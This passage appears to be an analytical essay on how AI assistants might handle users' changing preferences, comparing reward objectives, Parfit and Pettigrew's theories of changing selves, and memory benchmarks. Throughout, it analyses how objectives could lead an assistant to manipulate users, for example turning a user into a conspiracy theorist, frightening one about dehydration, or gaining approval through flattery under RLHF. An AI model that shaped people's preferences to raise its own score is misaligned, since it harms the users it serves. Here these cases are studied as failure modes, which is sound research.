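Another objective scores everything by the person's first reward function. If Bob starts in his ordinary state, this removes the incentive, and the assistant does nothing. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps showing him theories. If he then recovers by chance, it converts him again, because his new wishes don't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

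Initial reward can also lead an assistant to change the preferences it serves. Derek, adapted from Parfit's example of a poet, wants above all to write poetry, even if it would not make him happy. He does not act on this desire, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate being one. His initial preferences still imply that the assistant should push him to become a poet and to remain one. Each step of encouragement scores −10 by the preferences he has as a poet, so a hundred steps total −1,000.

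Carroll and colleagues mark this result as undesirable. That seems right about keeping him there, but less clearly right about the first push. Derek's ambition never depended on enjoying the work, and a person may reasonably want help with something he expects to find miserable. The case against pushing him rests partly on giving his later aversion more weight than an ambition he will have lost, and the philosophical rules differ on whether to do that.

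They describe initial reward as broadly equivalent to Parfit's present-aim theory, but add that the comparison may work only if the assistant keeps making new plans. Parfit's theory changes its advice when the person's preferences change, whereas initial reward keeps using the same θ₀ for as long as the assistant runs. If the assistant instead makes a new plan at every step from the person's current preferences, it encourages Derek while he is ambitious and stops once he dislikes the life. That is closer to the present-aim theory, though it still gives the ambitious Derek no reason to consider how he will feel later.

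### Choosing a different judge

The next five objectives change who scores the steps, or limit what the assistant may do.

Under final reward, the person judges the whole course by her latest standards. This has some appeal if people grow wiser, but the assistant can choose which later self will do the judging. In Bob's case, it shows him the conspiracy theories even at a horizon of one step, because conspiracist Bob then scores that step at 100, while ordinary Bob would score inaction at 10. The "thank you" theory of compulsory treatment has the same weakness when it relies on gratitude alone.

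Companies often train chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward when each word or word fragment is treated as a step. The reader judges the answer after it has affected her, so a chatbot could gain approval through flattery or a tone of authority. If we treat each whole answer as one step, the training looks more like myopic reward. These comparisons need strong assumptions, including that the system can tell what cognitive state the person is in.

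Natural-shifts reward uses the standards the person would have had if the assistant had done nothing. This avoids one kind of lock-in, because it allows for her to grow up or change her mind on her own. But without help Derek would have stayed ambitious and not become a poet, so the assistant judges every step by his ambitious standards and pushes him into poetry anyway. Bricker saw no reason to consult the selves a person would have been in a life he does not lead, but under this objective the assistant consults only those selves.

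Constrained real-time reward prevents this by ruling out any policy that changes how the person develops. The assistant therefore leaves Bob and Derek alone, but it would also have to do the same with a student who could learn to enjoy mathematics with a good tutor.

Myopic reward covers only the current step. It is narrower than the present-aim theory because it leaves out what the person now wants for later times. It may be hard to tell whether a system is myopic in practice. If engineers train a recommender to pick the video that predicts the longest viewing session, and keep retraining it on the results, it can under favourable conditions come to behave as if it plans ahead.

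Privileged reward evaluates outcomes by the standards of one cognitive state, which it treats as the correct one. Choosing ordinary Bob's standards gives the answer most people want, but the formula doesn't specify that choice. Fixing the standards also doesn't guarantee that the person will stay the same, since applying ambitious Derek's standards turns him into an unhappy poet.

### Policies that every self prefers to inaction

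ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to be at least as good as having the assistant do nothing, judged by the person's preferences in every reachable cognitive state. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the assistant picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy that meets it is better for some cognitive state and worse for none.

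This can allow real changes. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The self who might become a cook prefers cooking, the self who might become a teacher prefers teaching, and the present, undecided self would be glad of either, but all three rank remaining undecided last. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. It does not need to compare how strong the selves' preferences are, because each self uses its own scale to compare the policy only with inaction.

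With Bob, however, any policy that ever shows him a theory is worse than inaction for ordinary Bob, so the assistant can only do nothing. One reachable cognitive state is enough to rule out a policy, and real people can reach far more states than Bob can, including some very odd ones, so a realistic version of the rule could be even more restrictive.

The rule also protects people less than it seems to. Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one, which he scores at −1. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he raises his target to three and drinks two. His original self scores this at 0, an improvement, and his frightened self also prefers drinking two units to drinking one. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to frighten him, even though Charlie, now anxious and still short of his target, scores his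 own life at −5.

A second weakness appears if we let an assistant do several jobs, which the examples do not. Unambiguous desirability compares whole policies, so a useful service can pay for unwelcome influence. Suppose the assistant also does paperwork that both Bobs value at 200 a step. Over three steps:

| | Ordinary Bob's total | Conspiracist Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −300 |
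| Paperwork only | 630 | 300 |
| Paperwork and conspiracy theories | 300 | 900 |

Both Bobs prefer the last policy to inaction, and neither of the two paperwork policies is better for both of them, so ParetoUD permits either. This means the assistant may turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist as long as it does enough of his paperwork. A designer could try to prevent this by applying the test to each action separately, but that would bring back the problem of excessive caution.

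### How far the finding depends on the examples

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing influence people would not want or is too cautious to be much use. These are the policies they derive for three of their examples:

| Objective | Bob (three steps or more, ordinary at first) | Derek | Clickbait (short horizon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show theories | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
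| Final | Show theories | Push him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Do nothing | Push him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shifts | Do nothing | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Push him | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
| Privileged | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Leave him alone | News |

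They present the examples as proofs that failures exist, and simple examples are enough for that. An objective that converts Bob is not safe to use everywhere, even if Bob's case is artificial. But the examples don't show how often an assistant would face such a choice, and comparing eight objectives does not prove that no better one exists. They say only that a straightforward solution "may not exist".

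Real-time reward is more sensitive to Bob's later pleasure than to the score he gives his first exposure. If ordinary Bob scored that exposure at −1,000 instead of −100, real-time reward would still favour converting him from a horizon of 13 steps. If the exposure stayed at −100 but conspiracist Bob scored each theory at 11 instead of 100, real-time reward would favour conversion only from 112 steps, and at 10 it never would. The result therefore depends on the new Bob being more satisfied than the old one on a shared scale. Carroll and colleagues do not commit to such a scale, and they point out that if each Bob could raise his own scores to defeat the other, the contest would never end. Final reward would favour converting Bob for a score of only 11, even at a horizon of one step.

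The examples give weaker support to the charge of excessive caution. Carroll and colleagues roughly mark how acceptable each policy is and invite readers to disagree. Constrained real-time reward gets a good or fairly good mark in all five of the examples they mark, because doing nothing, or serving ordinary news, is acceptable in each. Their better argument is that people use tutors and therapy chatbots to change, so an assistant that is not allowed to influence anyone could not do those jobs.

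One of the five examples comes close to showing this. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so someone who thinks the assistant should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone cannot get both results from any formula that uses only this information.

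One objection is that the description leaves out the difference between exercise and misinformation. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but doubt that designers can include everything relevant. They also acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly score a move from one cognitive state to another. This omission seems more serious than the small size of the examples. For instance, the model cannot directly record the objection of the wife whose husband secretly drugged her.

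Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond to this kind of gap by judging the whole path a person's preferences take as they develop. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, all of which can change as the person interacts with an AI system. They argue that designers should keep the path coherent, grounded in good evidence, and protected against manipulation. They also argue that the person should endorse the path on reflection and remain able to act under uncertainty.

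Such conditions could distinguish Diana from Bob, since exercise does not change her by misinforming her. But the distinction depends mostly on the conditions about evidence and manipulation, which already contain a judgment about which influences are acceptable. Conspiracist Bob might well find his new outlook coherent and endorse it after what he regards as careful reflection. Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people what they want helps to form their preferences. If so, an assistant could start to influence Bob just by asking him for his scores, before taking any of the actions in the model.

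### Would averaging or voting do better?

The eight objectives include neither Pettigrew's weighted average nor a vote between selves. The calculations below apply those rules to Bob and are not results from Carroll and colleagues' paper.

Under Pettigrew's rule, each self that would exist scores the whole course of events. Over three steps of conspiracy theories, ordinary Bob gives the course −300 and conspiracist Bob gives it 300. Bob is ordinary for one step and a conspiracy theorist for two, so with equal weight for each step the average is 100. Doing nothing leaves him ordinary throughout and scores 30. The figures match those for real-time reward because the assistant repeats one action, so it starts converting him at the same horizon length.

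Unequal weights can stop this. If Bob's initial self gets more than 45 per cent of the weight, doing nothing scores highest at every horizon. Equal weighting fails because his share shrinks as the horizon grows, from a half at two steps to a third at three. Guaranteeing the initial self a share therefore improves on real-time reward in this case, but it doesn't protect against influence in general. In Derek's case, giving the initial self more weight strengthens the case for pushing him into poetry.

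The result also depends on whether merely possible selves get any weight. Suppose a designer gives both Bobs fixed weights, whatever the assistant does. Conspiracist Bob's −100 then counts against inaction even if he never exists, and the assistant leaves Bob alone only if ordinary Bob has at least about 65 per cent of the weight. Carroll and colleagues treat a fixed mixture like this as a form of privileged reward. Pettigrew's version is better here because it gives no weight to a possible self's complaint about never being brought into existence.

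Under a voting rule, the assistant's choice changes the electorate. If Bob's self at each of the three steps has a vote, showing him the theories wins two to one among the selves that result from showing them, and doing nothing wins three to nothing among the selves that result from doing nothing. We can instead use the Borda count and score each option by the selves it would produce. Doing nothing then averages 2 points and showing the theories about 1.67, so the assistant leaves Bob alone however long the horizon. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the scores swap and the assistant keeps him as he is. In this example, the vote gives the same answers as initial reward, including the lock-in.

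*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) suggests another way of combining selves, though it is mainly about groups. In its example, an assistant books dinners for five friends. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had the kind of restaurant they prefer. It multiplies the counts from every check together, treating each friend at each check as a separate individual. This product, which economists call Nash welfare, favours taking turns. With two friends and ten dinners, an even split scores 5 × 5 = 25, while a nine-to-one split scores 9 × 1 = 9.

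This could suit one person whose tastes alternate, provided that she has only now-for-now preferences. However, the assistant would still have an incentive to influence preferences. If it persuaded both friends to like the same restaurant, it would score 10 × 10 = 100, and Klassen and colleagues warn that less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy. We also cannot apply the product directly to Bob, because some of his scores are negative, and multiplying the scores of two deeply unhappy selves would give a positive result. Carroll and colleagues briefly considered Nash welfare and protecting the worst-off self, and did not expect either to handle influence better than the eight objectives.

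None of these rules can treat Diana and Bob differently based on their scores alone. Pettigrew's rule has one advantage in that its weights can depend on other facts. A designer could give little weight to a self produced by misinformation and more to one produced by exercise. The assistant might then nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but only because the designer had already decided which changes were legitimate.

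## What an assistant would need to know to apply each rule

Suppose that Alice, in the example from Carroll and colleagues, asks for a burger three months after telling her assistant to refuse such requests. What the assistant should do, and what it has to find out first, depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the assistant should do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Count only what she wants at a time for that time | Order the burger, unless it would frustrate stronger wishes she will have later about her health at those times | How strong tonight's wish is, what she will want later, and how the burger affects it |
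| Let present preferences decide | Order it, unless on the whole she still wants the ban to hold | What she wants now, including what she wants for later |
| Intensity × duration | Follow the wish with the larger product | How strong both wishes are, when each began, and how long the new one will last |
| Average the utilities of her selves | Order it if the weighted average is higher with the burger | Each self's ratings, the weights, and the chance that her values have changed |
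| Let the times of her life vote | Follow the majority | What she wants in each period, and how to divide her life into periods |
| Set aside conditional preferences | Order it if she wanted the ban only for as long as she cared about her diet; otherwise use another rule | The condition, and whether it still holds |

The assistant's main difficulty is that a passing craving and a real change of mind can lead to the same message. Suppose Alice has wanted the ban at strength 3 for ninety days, so it scores 270 (strength times days). A craving of strength 10 that lasts two hours scores less than 1, so the assistant should refuse. But if she has given up dieting and will want to eat freely at strength 3 for the next year, her new wish scores 1,095, and the assistant should place the order.

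Dates are the easiest of these facts to get, because the assistant can keep a log. But the log only shows when Alice said something, and she may have stopped caring about the diet weeks before she said so. How strongly she held each preference is harder to establish, for the same reasons that it is hard to compare any two selves. Alice can state the conditions herself if the assistant asks in time, but the assistant would still need the forecasts.

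### How well people foresee their own preferences

Even Alice, the obvious person to ask, may mispredict her later preferences, because people tend to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), by George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, named this tendency projection bias.

One experiment comes close to Alice's situation. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. In this group, 78 per cent of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56 per cent of those who had just eaten. Their hunger when choosing should have made no difference to what they wanted a week later.

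The effect also appears in shops' records, though it is small there. Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang studied orders for cold-weather clothing in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007). They estimated that customers were about 4 per cent more likely to return an item if the day they ordered it was 30°F colder.

For longer periods, the best-known evidence is *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of people aged thirty with the memories of people aged forty. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. In a smaller study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite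 band in ten years, but $80 to see a band today that had been their favourite ten years ago.

This comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this for personality against a separate survey that had tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart, and found that remembered change was close to measured change. That check does not cover tastes. Someone may also expect her tastes to change without knowing in which direction, so "the same as now" could still be her best guess about any particular taste. The study is therefore better evidence that people underestimate how much they will change than that they could have forecast more accurately.

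Projection bias could have affected both of Alice's requests. If she asked for the ban just after dinner, she probably underestimated how much she would want a burger on a hungry evening. If she is hungry now, she probably underestimates how much she will care about her health tomorrow. The bias therefore doesn't favour either request, but it is a reason to ask her about the ban when she is neither hungry nor full.

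An assistant with good records might predict some of her preferences better than she can. If on six hungry evenings she has lifted the ban and then restored it the next morning, the assistant has good evidence that she will want it back tomorrow morning if she lifts it tonight. Records help much less with a change she has never been through, such as becoming a parent.

### How well assistants keep track of changing users

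To use such records, an assistant has to notice what a person wants and when it changes. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test of this, PersonaMem, which uses twenty invented people whose preferences change over as many as sixty conversations. The model has to choose which of four replies fits the person's current situation, and the wrong replies use outdated or irrelevant information. The best models of the time scored about 50 per cent, where guessing would score 25. On average, the fifteen models tested did better at describing how a preference had changed (62 per cent) than at acknowledging the latest one (43 per cent).

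People don't usually state their preferences to a chatbot, but they may reveal what they like to eat by asking for help with an email about dinner. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on preferences that people mostly reveal in passing, and leading models scored 37 to 48 per cent. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 53 per cent, so part of the problem may have been a lack of suitable training.

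The third version, by Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, draws on more than a million records of real activity on social media. The researchers pooled and resampled the records to protect people's privacy, then used a model to add invented details and conversations. They tested eight combinations of a model and a way of giving it access to the user's history. These are the results most relevant to changing preferences, on a scale from 0 to 100:

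| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 47.7 | 53.7 |
| Answering after a preference has changed or expired | 56.9 | 79.7 |
| Following an instruction about the user's feed for up to a week | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Using a short-term interest while it lasts and dropping it afterwards | 44.9 | 60.3 |
| Finding an old item from a vague description | 6.2 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.5 with a short written summary of the user that it kept revising scored highest at handling changed preferences and lowest at finding old items. Such a summary may be enough for a rule that follows present preferences, but it would be a poor basis for a rule that depends on how long Alice has wanted the ban.

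The activity in this test covers only thirty days. In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated fifteen months in the lives of ten people and tested five memory systems at the end of each quarter. No system was best at both keeping facts that stayed true and replacing facts that changed. For recently changed preferences, the best system averaged 68 per cent and the others 56 to 59. One system's score fell from 89 per cent at the second checkpoint to 39 at the last, apparently because it merged new statements into old notes.

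One of their examples suggests how Alice's ban could disappear. A simulated user said in a single email that he preferred to learn from detailed technical papers. One system, which repeatedly combines similar memories into summaries, answered correctly at the first three checkpoints. By the last, it mentioned only that he liked hands-on learning, because records of workshops and cooking had displaced the email. Alice also stated her ban only once, and such a system could lose it among records of her dinners. It would then give more weight to whatever she does most often, even though nobody chose that rule.

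Xie and colleagues trace more than 93 per cent of the failures they analysed to what the memory system retrieved. But good recall isn't enough. In *BenchPreS* (2026), all ten models could recall every preference they had been given, but they mainly struggled to judge when a preference applied.

### The rule behind the tests

Most of these tests treat the newest preference as the right one. Xie and colleagues reward a system only when it overwrites the old value, and the third version of Jiang and colleagues' test counts reliance on an outdated preference as a serious failure. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which the assistant must select the preference that is valid after an update. *TEPA* (2026) uses a simple method called "last-write-wins" as one of its comparisons.

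Following the latest statement is close to letting present preferences decide, although a person's latest statement can differ from what she now wants on the whole. It works well for changes like the one *HabitusMem* (2026) mentions, in which a user moves house and gives a new delivery address, because the old address is no longer correct. Alice's ban can't go out of date in this way, because it was an instruction about how to treat her later requests. If the assistant lets her latest statement replace the ban, it will fail on exactly the occasions she made it for.

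In these tests, the designers wrote a current preference for each simulated person, so each question has a correct answer. A high score therefore shows that a system can follow the rule the designers chose, but it gives no evidence that the rule is right for Alice.

Some tests cover conflicts other than updates. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier tests and found that nine covered only updates and one covered no conflicts at all. Its own test adds false statements that should not replace a stable fact, and preferences that hold only under certain conditions. An assistant would need to handle conditional preferences to recognise that a wish for the ban depended on Alice still caring about her diet.

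Jiang and colleagues also do not treat every departure from a preference as a change in that preference. When they build a user's profile, they count each supporting action that clearly expresses a preference as 1 point and each weaker signal as half a point. A long-term preference needs at least 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is not. By that standard, neither Alice's single request for the ban nor one burger would be enough to show a lasting preference or a change of mind.

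*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses cases that have no uniquely correct response. Of its 541 cases, 121 involve people who repeatedly take something up, drop it and try again. The user asks for ordinary help, for instance with an exercise routine, without saying which phase she is in. The researchers grade whether the assistant notices the conflict, explains it from the records, avoids overconfidence and asks a useful question. The five models they tested were better at noticing conflicts than at adjusting their advice or asking for the missing information, even when they had all the relevant records. This grading presupposes that an assistant should not settle such conflicts by a fixed rule, so someone who thinks present preferences always decide would reject it.

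### Why approval afterwards is not enough

An assistant could avoid forecasting by acting first and checking later whether Alice is glad. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test like this for nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making one expensive or difficult to choose, as when a cafeteria lists healthy food first. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given enough time, full information and clear reasoning.

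*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) takes up an objection that L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised. Suppose a man prefers life without children, the government nudges him to adopt, and he comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the nudge. His approval comes from values that the nudge gave him, so it does not show that the nudge served the values he had before.

Asking both before and afterwards would block this nudge, since the man would object beforehand. But Pettigrew shows that this is not enough either. A second man values both lives highly and slightly prefers being a parent. If he adopts, he will come to think poorly of his life, though he will think even less of life without the child. He would approve of the nudge at both times, and yet he seems better off without it. These are Pettigrew's numbers for the two men:

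| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| First man, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| First man, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Second man, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Second man, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either man does not adopt, he keeps his original values. Pettigrew therefore changes the question but still asks it both before and after the nudge. A nudge is legitimate if the weighted average of the person's utilities favours it both times, using the weights he gives his selves each time.

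Suppose each man initially gives his present self three-quarters of the weight. For the first man, parenthood averages ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. If he again gives his current self more weight after adopting, parenthood comes out even further ahead, so the nudge is legitimate. For the second man, parenthood averages ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying childless, so the nudge is not legitimate.

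The first result is surprising because Pettigrew introduced this case as a nudge that seems illegitimate. With his numbers, the average favours adoption whenever the later self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. The test protects people from changes that would leave them unhappy, but gives little protection if they would be delighted afterwards.

### Would the averaging test work for an assistant?

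This weakness matters more for an assistant, which might find ways to make people very satisfied with their new preferences. If Bob's present self gets three-quarters of the weight, three steps of conspiracy theories average −150, against 30 for inaction, so the test would protect him from them. But if conspiracist Bob scored each step at 1,000 instead of 100, the average would be 525 and the test would permit the conversion.

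An assistant may find it easier than a government does to learn how much weight a person gives to his past, present and future selves. Pettigrew suggests looking at what the person says and how he has chosen before, and at what other people say and choose. If a man says that he cannot recognise himself in the parent he would become, he probably gives that self little weight. Someone who has talked to an assistant for years may have told it many such things.

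Often, though, people have not decided how much weight to give their later selves. In that case, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it. Otherwise a government would be shaping its citizens' goals, which he thinks is wrong for the same reason that party propaganda in schools is wrong. He suggests the objection may apply to any "actor with very significant power over my life". That could well include a company whose assistant advises millions of people every day.

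He also thinks the person's own view of what is rational should nearly always prevail. Suppose a man cares so little about his retirement that he will not raise his pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. If he has considered the arguments and thinks his attitude is rational, a nudger who disagrees should leave him alone. Likewise, an assistant should not correct Alice's attitude to her later health just because its designers would discount the future less than she does.

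For Alice, the test could justify listing salads above burgers, particularly if she still cares about her diet and is only hungry. It would not by itself justify refusing her order, because a refusal removes an option and so isn't a nudge. Pettigrew adds that the test should be whether she is glad to have been nudged, because she might be glad she had the salad and still resent the interference. Her January request is good evidence that she wanted this kind of help, though a real change of mind since then would weaken that evidence.

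### Acting without settling the rule

Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. Similarly, Yang and colleagues give an assistant options besides committing to one answer. It can ask, make its advice conditional, defer the decision or suggest a trial that the person can undo.

The easiest time to ask about conditions is when Alice requests the ban. The assistant could ask whether she wants it to refuse even if she has given up dieting, or only when she is tired and hungry, and how it should tell the difference. She might say that she will confirm any change after breakfast. Her answer could remove the conflict altogether, but asking takes up her attention, and a question about every standing request would soon become tiresome. She would also have to imagine a state she is not in, which people tend to do badly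 because of projection bias, and the conditions the assistant mentions may influence her answer.

To keep options reversible, an assistant might order tonight's burger without deleting the ban. Alice gets what she wants this evening and can return to her diet tomorrow without having to set up the ban again. But the ban no longer binds her, and a hundred exceptions may do harm that she cannot reverse, even if each seemed harmless. For larger choices, flexibility often costs money, as when someone rents for a year before buying a house or pays extra for a refundable ticket.

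Delay makes most sense when a switch is expensive to undo. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to cancel a gym membership that costs £40 a month and would cost £300 to start again. If only money matters, waiting a month is worthwhile when the chance that she will change her mind in that time is above about 13 per cent (40 ÷ 300). The assistant needs a forecast too, but only a rough one, which it may be able to make from her past cancellations.

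But waiting always favors the older preference, which stays in force in the meantime. An hour's wait for a burger is a minor nuisance and may outlast the craving, but a convert with a year to live could lose much of her remaining time to a delay of several months. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes finding the right level of strictness as a universal challenge for tools that help people limit their own social media use. A delay that Alice can override at once will not help her on a hungry evening, but one she can never override will hold her to the diet even after she has thought it over and given it up.
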